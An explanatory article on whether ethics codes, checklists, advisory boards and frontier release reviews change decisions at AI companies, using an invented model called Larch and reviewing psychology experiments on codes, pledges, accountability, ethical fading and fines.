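# Do ethics reviews and checklists change decisions inside AI companies?

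## What ethics reviews in AI companies are and what it means to change a decision

An ethics review is any set procedure in which people examine a project for possible harm before someone decides what to do with it. To do this, AI companies publish principles, give engineers lists of questions, consult expert panels, and require tests and a formal sign-off before releasing a new model. Hospitals and universities have used similar procedures for much longer, such as surgical checklists and committees that approve research on human subjects.

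People disagree about whether ethics reviews and checklists change what AI companies build and sell. A review can stop a harmful product, or only record that somebody looked at it before it shipped unchanged. Both kinds of review leave minutes and signatures, so the paperwork alone rarely shows which kind a company has.

### The procedures

A code of ethics is a written statement of the conduct that a company or profession expects of its members. Executives or a professional body write it, and it applies to everyone at all times rather than at a particular point in a project. It has an effect only if an employee remembers it and acts on it, or if a manager enforces it. Companies therefore add training and more detailed rules. Microsoft says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that 99% of employees completed its latest business conduct course, which covers responsible AI.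 The report also describes an internal standard that turns the company's AI principles into requirements for product teams.

An ethics decision model is a fixed sequence of steps or questions that a person or team works through whenever they face an ethical choice. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, teach one with four steps. Users first identify the features of a project that raise concern, then work out which general requirements, such as privacy or human oversight, each concern involves. Next they choose technical or organisational measures, and finally they check where the measures conflict. Audit logs, for instance, make it easier to hold someone accountable but create a privacy risk. The result is a reasoned opinion that nobody is required to follow.

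A checklist is a simpler process in which somebody goes through a list of questions at a set point. Prégent and Grinbaum deliberately keep the checklist for their first step incomplete, because they want it to start a discussion among people who do not know where to begin. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposed scheme for checking AI systems against ethical principles, has questions for every principle at every stage of development, from the business idea to monitoring after launch. The person who fills in the answers is often a member of the project team, who usually wants the project to go ahead. A checklist can hold up a product if nobody can launch it until a reviewer accepts the answers, but not if the form is just filed away. Critics also worry about a "tick-box" habit, in which people take a completed list as proof that they have met the requirement.

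An advisory board gives an opinion that the company is free to ignore. Its members may come from outside the company. For example, OpenAI planned to bring security practitioners into a "Frontier Risk Council" (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). Some companies have more than one body. The software maker SAP has an external advisory board and an internal ethics committee (*SCOR*, 2025). Advisory boards can take up a single hard case or the company's general direction, at any stage.

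A committee's name doesn't reliably show how much power it has. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council made up of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Despite its members' seniority, the council only makes recommendations, while the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases.

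That forum carries out a release review, the internal process that decides whether, when and with what safeguards a company makes a model available. At the largest developers, this review usually follows a safety framework, a published policy on how the developer tests for severe risks and responds to them. These frameworks often contain if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. Some promises are broader. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Other promises are looser. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the goals in the company's safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments".

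OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a release review for every frontier model the company plans to release, some powerful systems that only staff will use, and major changes to existing models. Staff test the model and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a report on the planned safeguards. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different release conditions.

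The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release. That same leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without involving the group. The board of directors can reverse the decision. The chief executive and the board therefore have binding authority, a reviewer's power to stop a release or set conditions on it, which the group lacks. These rules date from April 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing another version.

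AI agents now do some of the reviewing at frontier companies by summarising and analysing evaluation findings, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

### One model from training to launch

Suppose a company is planning Larch, an invented general-purpose model that it hopes to sell to hospitals and laboratories. There is almost nothing to test yet. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) points out that business executives, lawyers and marketing staff may take part at this stage, and that their early choices affect every later one. A product manager suggests that insurers could use Larch to rank patients by cost. When a colleague objects that this breaks the company's code of ethics, the manager drops the idea. The code has changed a decision, although nobody recorded the conversation.

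Next the engineers want to use hospital records as training data. The team leader takes them through the decision model. The concern is consent and the requirement is privacy, so the obvious measure is to remove personal details. In the last step the team finds a conflict, because removing those details will make it harder to check whether Larch works worse for some groups of patients. The team agrees on a compromise and completes a checklist before collecting any data.

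The timing of a review matters a good deal. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), a study of how conferences handle ethical concerns about AI papers, argues for giving feedback while authors can still change their choices, because data collection and experiments may be over by the time they submit a full paper. The same applies to Larch, where a question about consent is easy to address before training but may mean losing a whole training run if it comes up afterwards.

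The advisory board meets while the model is training. It recommends that the company sell Larch only to licensed hospitals for the first year. Management thanks the board and takes time to consider the proposal.

The company's own staff will use Larch before any customer does, and a company can require a separate check before that step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), internal use of GPT-6 Astra had to wait for a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Larch passes its check for internal use.

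The release review comes last. Tests show that Larch gives beginners real help with dangerous biology, which puts it over a capability threshold. The review group asks for a filter on such requests and a two-week delay to test it. The chief executive agrees to the filter but refuses the delay. On launch day the company publishes a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card describes the filter but leaves out the insurers, the argument over hospital records and the refused delay.

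### What counts as a changed decision

The filter counts as a success for the release review only if Larch would have launched without the filter had there been no review. A review changes a decision when the company does something different from what it would have done without the review. If the engineers had already planned the filter, the review only recorded their decision. This counterfactual test is hard to apply because Larch launches once, with the review in place, and nobody can observe how it would have launched otherwise.

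Where there is a difference, its size matters too. The outcome scale sorts the results of a review into five levels.

| Result | What it would look like for Larch |
|---|---|
| No change | Larch launches as planned |
| Changed wording | The company rewrites the system card or adds a warning, and the product stays the same |
| Added safeguard | Larch launches with a filter that it would otherwise have lacked |
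| Delayed or restricted release | Larch launches later, or only to licensed hospitals |
| Cancellation | The company does not launch Larch |

When a review has several results, the highest one counts. The scale measures how far a decision moved from the plan, not how much harm the review prevented. A good filter may protect more people than a month's delay, and cancelling a harmless product protects nobody. "No change" is also the right result for a project that was already safe.

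### Why the effect is hard to measure

The insurers' ranking tool never reached a reviewer. Teams learn what reviewers dislike and drop such projects early or never propose them, and the review's own records don't show this deterrent effect. A review might therefore reject almost no projects either because it is strict and respected, so few bad ones reach it, or because everyone ignores it.

Published criteria help a team predict a review's outcome. Microsoft gives extra scrutiny, called a Sensitive Uses review, to AI systems whose use or misuse could seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A team that reads the list may abandon a harmful idea, or it may describe the same idea in milder words so that it seems to fall outside the criteria. The record looks the same in both cases.

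The number of reviews a company conducts is weak evidence of whether they change decisions. Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases between July 2025 and June 2026, out of more than 1,900 since 2019, and reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same twelve months. More than 30% of the 450 cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous tools, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. These figures cover the volume and type of work reviewed, but judging the reviews' influence would require knowing how many projects they changed.

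Outsiders hear about a skewed sample of individual cases. Companies like to publicise reviews that make them look careful. In 2023, for example, Microsoft said it had declined to build certain AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Companies sometimes publish their failings too. Anthropic's policy page (2026) has a list from 2024 of times the company fell short of its own framework, including a set of evaluations it finished three days late. But Anthropic chose what to list and judged for itself that the risk was minimal. Leaks are skewed the other way, because employees who have seen a review work well have little reason to call a journalist. Academic research has a related problem called publication bias, in which researchers and journals publish positive results more often than null results.

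Even a well-documented change may have had another cause. If the chief executive had granted Larch's two-week delay, the reason might have been a shortage of computing capacity that month or a call from a regulator. Written reasons help somewhat. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the company documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable. Such a document explains the company's decision but doesn't show what it would have decided without a review. A dated launch plan from before the review would be better evidence, because researchers could compare it with what happened.

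Experimenters can get closer to the counterfactual. They assign people at random to work with a code or checklist, or without one, and the group without it stands in for the world in which there was no review. They often report the result as an effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages measured in standard deviations:

*d* = (average with the procedure − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

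A *d* of 0.5 means that the averages differ by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary.

### One record, several readings

At a hypothetical company, reviewers assess 100 proposed launches in a year and flag 20 of them. Of those 20, 12 go ahead with new wording, 5 gain a safeguard, 2 are delayed and 1 never happens. The 80 unflagged launches go ahead unchanged.

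The head of the review team can truthfully report that every flag led to a change. A critic can also truthfully say that 99 of the 100 products launched and that 92 of the products themselves did not change. By the critic's standard, the review made a real difference to 8 of the 100. If company policy promises that reviews will reduce harm, and the reviewers mostly edit documents, the critic may call this decoupling, the gap between an organisation's formal policy and what its staff do in practice.

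Suppose that someone interviews the teams and learns that engineers had already scheduled 3 of the 5 safeguards, that a shortage of chips caused one of the delays, and that the cancelled product had lost its only customer. The review then caused only 2 safeguards and 1 delay, so the number of projects it changed falls from 8 to 3. The interviewer also finds ten more teams that gave up an idea because they expected the reviewers to refuse it. With those included, the review changed 13 of 110 projects, or about 12%, and 10 of those 13 never reached the reviewers.

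None of these figures measures the harm caused by the 80 launches that nobody flagged. The reviewers were right to let them through if all of them were harmless, but if ten of the products later injured people, the reviewers missed more harmful products than the critic credits them with changing.

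## Experiments on codes, pledges, checklists and being held to account

In experiments, psychologists and software researchers have given participants a code of ethics, asked them to recall moral rules, moved the signature line on a form, and told them they would have to justify their opinions. Reading a code and moving the signature line made no detectable difference in the largest or most relevant tests. Expecting to justify a decision changes how people think, sometimes for the worse.

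### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decision making. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018) by asking 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short fictional situations.

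The researchers first tried asking people about ethical decisions from their own work, but found that interviewees might not remember any or might not feel comfortable discussing them. So they turned to Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and sorted 82 posts about ethics into themes such as user data, code quality and honesty to customers. They wrote some vignettes from these and borrowed others from an earlier experiment on business students. For the final set, they favoured vignettes that had divided their pilot participants, because people don't need a code when the right choice is obvious.

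Each participant imagined having just joined a company as its lead developer. The researchers chose about half of them at random and told them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version of it and linked to the full text. For each vignette, participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

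The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, among students or professionals. Leaving out the students who barely looked at the code didn't change this. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during inspections. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 chose to write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it. About 40% of professionals were willing to cheat a regulator, so there was plenty of room for the code to improve the answers.

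The experiment was small, though, and could have missed a modest effect. By a rough calculation, groups of 49 and 56 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference on a choice like this one only if the difference is at least about 27 percentage points. On the vignette about user data, 28% of students with the code and 44% without it picked the same option. Among professionals, the figures were 31% and 39%, respectively. Neither gap was large enough to rule out chance. The comparison group had also heard about the company's strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a one-line statement of values.

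McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two in which the code had no significant effect.

The researchers also found a pattern they had not set out to test. After the questionnaire, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Perhaps a vivid example of what went wrong elsewhere works better than a list of principles. But the study didn't control which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more careful anyway. A proper test would be to tell the story to a random half of the participants.

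A vignette isolates the effect of the code, which a case history can almost never do. But it also makes the ethical decision easier than it would be at a company about to launch a product. The vignette presents the problem in a few sentences, while at a company somebody has to spot it among hundreds of other tasks. Refusing also has no consequences on a questionnaire, because nobody has to tell a manager that the launch will slip. A code that fails to change answers under these easy conditions seems unlikely to do better under a deadline just by being read. The result doesn't show whether enforcing a code would help, because a real company can dismiss people for breaking its code and the fictional one could not.

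### Reminders and signatures

Other experimenters have measured behaviour directly by giving people a chance to cheat for money. Mazar, Amir and Ariely did this in 2008 to test a theory that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. If the theory is right, making people think about morality just before they are tempted should reduce cheating.

Each of the 229 participants first wrote down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read at school. They then had four minutes to work through 20 grids of numbers, looking in each for numbers that added up to exactly 10. Half the grids had no solution. Two participants, drawn at random, would receive $10 for every grid they reported solving. Some participants kept their worksheets and reported their own scores, so they could lie without being caught.

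Among participants who could cheat, those who listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. Participants who could not cheat solved about 3.1 whichever list they wrote. The reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating (*d* = 0.48).

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants (*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 2018). The original authors approved the procedure, and every laboratory registered its plan in advance. In the main analysis, which covered 19 of the laboratories, people who recalled the Commandments claimed an average of 0.11 more grids than people who listed books. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. A reduction of 0.09 grids would be about 6% of the 1.45-grid reduction in the original experiment.

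People usually sign a form at the bottom, after they have had the chance to lie on it. In a 2012 paper, since retracted, Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that moving the signature to the top made people more honest. In their first laboratory experiment, 101 participants claimed earnings and travel expenses on a mock tax form. Those who signed at the top overstated their performance much less than those who signed at the bottom, with an effect size of about 1.05. In a field experiment with 13,488 car insurance customers, those who signed at the top reported driving about 26,100 miles, against 23,700 for the others. The team interpreted the higher figure as a sign of honesty, because more driving usually means a higher premium.

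By 2020, 345 peer-reviewed publications had cited the idea that signing first makes people more honest, and governments had tried to put it into practice. The original team and two other researchers then reported that signing first did not reduce dishonesty, in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). They ran six studies with 5,794 participants in total. In one, people rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the sum, which should average 13. Those who signed first reported 14.76 on average and the rest reported 14.48, so both groups cheated a little and the early signature did not help. The team also repeated the first tax-form experiment with 1,235 people. The effect on claimed performance shrank from 1.05 to 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero.

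Kristal and colleagues also found that, before the insurance experiment began, customers in the sign-at-the-bottom group had already driven about 15,000 miles more, on average, than the others. Random assignment almost never produces a gap that large among 13,000 people. In August 2021, researchers presented evidence on the blog Data Colada that the insurance data were fabricated. The journal issued a retraction notice for the 2012 paper on 13 September, according to Mazar (2023), one of the paper's co-authors.

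Pledges may still be useful. The 2020 studies mainly compared two positions for a signature, and the researchers expressly left open whether honour codes and oaths work. Several laboratory studies have found less cheating when participants made a pledge before the task than when they made none. In all these tasks, however, participants know what the honest answer is. A pledge might therefore discourage an engineer from ticking "tested" for a test that nobody ran, but it is less obvious how it would help a team that sincerely but wrongly believes its model is safe enough.

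### Noticing, reasoning and acting

Even a well-meaning engineer has to notice an ethical problem before acting on it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, defines ethical sensitivity as a person's propensity to notice, analyse and act on the socially important aspects of their work. Boyd applies the idea to machine-learning engineers who select and prepare training data. At the time, researchers had put much effort into designing remedies for ethical problems in data, but knew little about how engineers would use them.

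Progress on one of these steps does not guarantee progress on the next. Suppose an engineer working on Larch, the invented model from the previous section, notices in the documentation for a set of hospital records that the patients agreed only to academic research. The engineer reasons correctly that selling Larch to hospitals would go beyond what the patients agreed to. But replacing the records would take six months, so the team uses them. The documentation would be a success in an experiment that counted the problems engineers spotted, but the result on the outcome scale would be "no change".

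Ethics training has the same difficulty. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (Waples, Antes and colleagues, 2009) pooled the results of 25 business ethics programmes and found that they had a minimal impact on outcomes related to people's ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. A summary of the paper from SIOP, a professional society for psychologists who study work, describes a small effect overall but larger ones on some outcomes. For a company, it matters which outcome a course improved, because better scores on a reasoning test do not by themselves stop a release.

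The teaching method also seems to matter. In pooled results, general discussion had an effect of *d* = 0.31 and training people to follow norms had an effect of *d* = 0.37, both considerably smaller than the effects of the best approaches. An effect of 0.37 means that the average trained person does better than about 64% of untrained people. Teaching norms is the approach closest to handing out a code of ethics, so its relatively weak effect is consistent with the ACM experiment.

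Ethics training can teach a decision model instead of norms. In *A sensemaking approach to ethics training for scientists*, Mumford, Connelly and colleagues describe a course they built around the strategies people use to make sense of ethical problems. They call their evidence that it works preliminary.

Researchers have recently tried related methods on people who build or design technology. Prégent and Grinbaum piloted their four-step model in eleven training sessions, including one in Serbia in June 2026 with 15 AI researchers and engineers. They watched where participants got stuck and whether the steps helped them move from naming a concern to taking practical action. This is a sensible way to improve a course, but it cannot show whether the training changes how engineers handle real projects.

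*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) came closer to measuring an effect. Fifteen small groups discussed the ethics of technology design with AI agents, and researchers surveyed participants before and after about their awareness of ethical issues and their reasoning about consequences. The researchers concluded that taking part made people more sensitive to ethical issues and led them to consider a wider range of them. One participant attributed this effect simply to having the chance to discuss ethics, so the conversation may have mattered more than the software. Scores may also have risen partly because participants learned what the researchers cared about. The surveys measured awareness and reasoning but did not test whether anyone would go on to change a design.

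Authors who submit papers on language technology through a major reviewing system must complete a checklist on ethics, social impact and reproducibility. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) analyses the responses from a large 2025 conference. It defines compliance as how often authors answer "yes", meaning that their paper reports the practice in question, and it also examines their justifications. Such data can expose careless answers, but they can't show the checklist's effect, because every author had to complete it and a careful author would have reported the practice anyway. To measure that effect, the organisers could give the checklist to a random half of authors before they begin their experiments and to the other half only at submission, then compare the research.

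### Having to justify a decision

An ethics review gives people questions and also makes them answer to somebody. Psychologists call this accountability, the expectation of having to explain and justify a judgement to others, and they have studied it far more thoroughly than they have AI checklists.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty and university tuition. They told some participants that their answers were anonymous. The others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant. Some of this group knew nothing about the other person's views, while the rest expected a liberal or a conservative.

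The researchers also asked roughly half the participants to write down their thoughts on each issue before stating a position, and the rest to do so afterwards. Trained scorers then rated the complexity of those thoughts from 1 to 7. A participant who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, one who recognised competing considerations scored 3, and one who also worked out how those considerations related to each other scored 5.

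| Whom participants expected to answer to | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought in the most complex way when they had not yet taken a position and could not guess what their listener wanted to hear. They had to prepare for objections from any direction. When they knew the listener's views, they moved towards them. On a 7-point scale where higher scores were more liberal, participants who had written their thoughts first averaged 5.49 if they expected a liberal listener and 4.37 if they expected a conservative one, compared with 4.80 for the anonymous group.

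After taking a position, accountable people mostly looked for reasons why they had been right. Their thinking narrowed only when they had both stated an opinion and expected to defend it, since the anonymous group's scores stayed about the same in either order. People who had to justify an existing position to a stranger thought less carefully (1.39) than people who did not have to justify it to anyone (1.64). A badly timed ethics review could therefore make a team's thinking worse than no review would.

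The scores are limited evidence of good judgement. Even the best group averaged about 2 out of 7, and a person can weigh many considerations and still reach a terrible conclusion. Other experiments have measured accuracy and bias more directly, with mixed results. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite studies in which accountability improved people's estimates of probability and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. They cite others in which it made people put more money into a failing project or pay attention to irrelevant details. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, organised their review around the conditions under which accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

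Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement and choice. He said accountability helps only when people answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

Reviewers also have to choose whether to hold a team accountable for how it reached its decision (process accountability) or for how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). A review before launch has to rely mostly on process, because no customer has used the product yet. Across three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (2011), process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where people could add up separate clues, but not in complex tasks, where they had to read the clues in combination.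 A release decision looks more like a complex task because, for instance, Larch's skill at biology is much more worrying if its filter is easy to bypass.

Some experiments have found no benefit in simple tasks either. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, participants had to justify their judgements on randomly selected trials. Their confidence fell, but their accuracy and methods stayed the same. Lower confidence could still be useful in a release review if it led a team to ask for another test.

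Over time, people can also start following a process just for show. Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence agencies, describe the worry that staff will focus on convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous, while the procedure becomes a ritual for deflecting awkward questions. People can also manipulate the outcomes they are judged on. When managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, they shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company.

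The laboratory studies leave out most of what makes a launch stressful. Participants arguing about the death penalty have no salary or product at stake, and they will probably never see their listener again. Work with managers suggests that these differences matter. In *Do the Right Thing*, professional staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Unlike typical laboratory subjects, they sometimes responded to accountability by emphasising the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to commit resources to a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

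Larch's developers went into their release review in a similar position. They had spent months on the model, had a launch date and could guess what the chief executive wanted. In the 1989 experiment, people began defending opinions they had marked on paper only minutes before. To get closer to the conditions that produced careful thought, the reviewers would have had to ask for the case against releasing Larch before anyone set the date, and management would have had to withhold its preference until the reviewers had the answers.

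## Experiments on ethical fading and moral licensing

An ethics review that has no effect wastes some time, but a company would have reason to scrap one that made people behave worse. Two ideas from psychology suggest how a review could do that. In ethical fading, people stop noticing the ethical side of a decision and treat it as a business or technical matter. A form with boxes and a deadline might encourage this. Moral licensing means behaving less well after doing something good, as if the good act had earned permission. A team that has just completed a careful review might feel entitled to be careless about its next decision.

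The evidence for ethical fading and moral licensing is weaker than their popularity suggests. Experiments on small penalties, the best-known trigger for fading, have given conflicting results. The pooled licensing effect nearly disappears after correction for publication bias, except in a small group of experiments where someone was watching the participants.

### How the ethical side of a decision fades

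*Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) describes fading as a form of self-deception in which people act in their own interest while sincerely believing that they have kept to their principles. It identifies four things that make this easier, all of which could plausibly be present at the company developing Larch.

Euphemism is one way ethical fading happens. *Ethical Fading*, a teaching page from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, gives the example of people who say they "greased the wheels" when they paid a bribe. Larch's engineers might log its dangerous answers about biology as "over-helpful completions", and then nobody would delay a launch over them.

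Standards can also slip gradually, because people tend to compare each step with the one before it. If every version of Larch answers a few more risky questions than the last, no single version looks like the place to stop, although someone who compared the tenth version with the first might be alarmed.

People also misjudge causes. An engineer who blames misuse entirely on the customer won't feel responsible for having made it easy. Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, connects this to an experiment in which people heard a voice and judged whether it was their own. Their answers depended partly on whether they felt good or bad about themselves at the time. Moore suggests that the same mental processes help people disown their immoral acts.

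Finally, people see a decision only from their own position, and self-interest affects what looks reasonable to them. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date may honestly find the safety evidence convincing.

A release review could interrupt this process, for instance by asking for a plain description of who might get hurt and comparing the new model with a much older one. It could also make things worse, because review forms have their own euphemisms, such as "residual risk: medium", and a reviewer's signature lets the team hold someone else responsible. Tenbrunsel and Messick argue that ethics training achieves little because it ignores these routes to self-deception. But their 2004 paper is theoretical, and experiments are needed to test whether fading works as they describe.

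Writers often use famous disasters to illustrate ethical fading. The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011) quotes Tenbrunsel on the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Engineers recommended postponing the launch, but managers at the contracting firm, asked to make a "management decision", went ahead. Similarly, in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the company's chief executive described the cheating software as a technical problem and told an American radio interviewer that he could not understand why anyone would call it an ethical one.

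Both cases fit the theory, but neither can test it, because a manager who saw the danger clearly and took the risk anyway would have had good reason to use the same language.

### Small penalties and business decisions

The main experimental evidence comes from *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999). Participants read about an industry that emitted toxic gas and decided whether to keep to an agreement. Some faced a modest fine if they broke it, and others faced no penalty. In the first two of the three studies, people cooperated less under weak sanctions than under none.

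The researchers explain this in two steps. The situation first signals what kind of decision people are making, which psychologists call a decision frame. People then reason in whatever way suits that frame. Without a fine, breaking the agreement looks like a question of right and wrong. With a fine it looks like a question of cost, and a small fine is cheap. Someone who thinks only about cost will break a rule whenever

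benefit of breaking it > chance of getting caught × size of the penalty

If skipping a test saves a team $100,000, and the company catches one team in ten and fines it $50,000, the expected penalty is $5,000. A team that considers only the money will skip the test. On this account, a large penalty should still work, because the expected penalty would exceed the savings. The danger comes from a penalty that is large enough to make people calculate but too small to deter them.

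When the researchers asked participants what type of decision they had faced, 96% chose "business" or "ethical", though the list also included options such as "legal" and "environmental". In the passage about Challenger, Tenbrunsel reports that more than 94% of people who saw a decision as ethical behaved ethically, compared with about 44% of those who saw the same decision as a business matter.

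That is a huge gap, but it doesn't show that the frame caused the behaviour, because the participants chose their own descriptions. Conscientious people may be more likely both to call a decision ethical and to behave well, and someone who has just broken an agreement may prefer to call it business. In *Stumbling Into Bad Behavior*, Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011) give a causal account in which the penalty led people to see the decision as financial, and that frame changed how they behaved. The experiments support the first step better than the second, because the researchers controlled the penalty but only measured the frame.

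In *It's Just Business*, Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2022) acknowledge that the earlier research gave relatively weak evidence that frames cause behaviour, so they tried to manipulate the frame directly. Their first study had 219 online participants. Some watched an advertisement about productivity at work, some watched one from the same company about a woman helping children to communicate, some watched a general one about smartphones, and a control group watched no video. Everyone then divided an imaginary $87 with an imaginary recipient, who knew only that the total was between $5 and $90. Participants told the recipient how much there was to divide, so they could lie and keep more.

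| What participants watched | Average understatement of the $87 |
|---|---|
| Business advertisement | $15.25 |
| Ethical advertisement | $5.76 |
| General advertisement | $19.25 |
| Nothing | $16.09 |

People in the business group lied by $9.49 more than people in the ethical group, an effect size of about 0.4. The comparison with the last two rows is more relevant to an ethics review. The business advertisement made people no less honest than no advertisement, while the ethical one made them more honest. If people already approach such decisions as business, a review can't do much harm by making the decisions seem businesslike, and it might do some good by raising the ethical question explicitly.

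That result would be encouraging if it were solid. In a second study, 179 students looked at a picture of money, the Ten Commandments or a fish before playing the same game. Those who saw the money reported weighing costs and benefits more, and those who saw the Commandments reported more concern for the recipient. The difference in actual lying was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant. Similarly, an earlier, striking finding that the Commandments prompt honesty did not hold up when 25 laboratories tested it. No real money changed hands in either study. The advertisement with the children may also have made people feel generous without making them see the decision as an ethical one.

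### Fines at day-care centres

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived after closing time and a teacher had to stay behind with their children. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Six centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, which they added to the monthly bill of about $380. The centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later without explanation.

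The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre per week, calculated from the figures for each centre.

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups roughly doubled at the day-care centers that introduced a fine, and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and can't rule out either. The first doesn't require any change in parents' morals. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who came late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They then learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. The second explanation, which is closer to ethical fading, is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not exploit,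 and came to see it as a service they could buy once there was a fine.

These explanations have different implications for a company. If the first is right, an ethics review could weaken good conduct by revealing how mild the consequences of misconduct are. Engineers who had imagined that hiding a failed test would end their careers might learn that it leads to a note in a quarterly report. The remedy would be a more serious consequence. If the second is right, the problem is letting people pay to break the rule. Suppose the company developing Larch lets a team launch with an unfinished safety test as long as the team pays for extra monitoring from its own budget. Managers may start to treat the missing test as something they can buy. They could not do that if the rule barred the launch until the test was finished.

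The economist Ariel Rubinstein was not convinced by the original experiment. In remarks that Econlib quotes, he complained that behavioural economists gladly accept intuitive, appealing results with too little criticism, citing the day-care paper as his example. The original researchers responded to some of his suggestions when they repeated the experiment. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) again compared six centres that introduced a fine with four that did not, this time recording each family's lateness. Late pickups rose again in the centres with a fine, and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had already often been late. This is useful support, but it comes from the same researchers, in a short report that they never expanded into a full published analysis.

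Other tests have supported the idea less. Online participants who imagined being parents at a day-care centre said they would be late less often when there was a fine, and went back to their earlier answers after it ended. They also showed little sign of caring less about social obligations. People who answer a survey don't have to leave work early to fetch a child, so this doesn't clearly refute the idea, but it does count against treating the Haifa result as a general law. In research on conservation, people even felt guiltier about failing to cooperate when there were formal sanctions.

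*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) suggests one explanation for the conflict. Participants received money for agreeing to do a task. Those who then failed to do it kept the money, but a partner had to do extra work. On average, people did the same amount whether they owed the partner nothing for breaking the agreement, a small sum or a sum in proportion to the extra work. The average stayed the same because participants who generally cared about others did less when they had to pay for breaking the agreement, while more selfish participants did more. When the money went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the participants who cared about others became more likely to keep the agreement. People may see paying the injured person as buying the right to break an agreement, but see paying a third party as a punishment.

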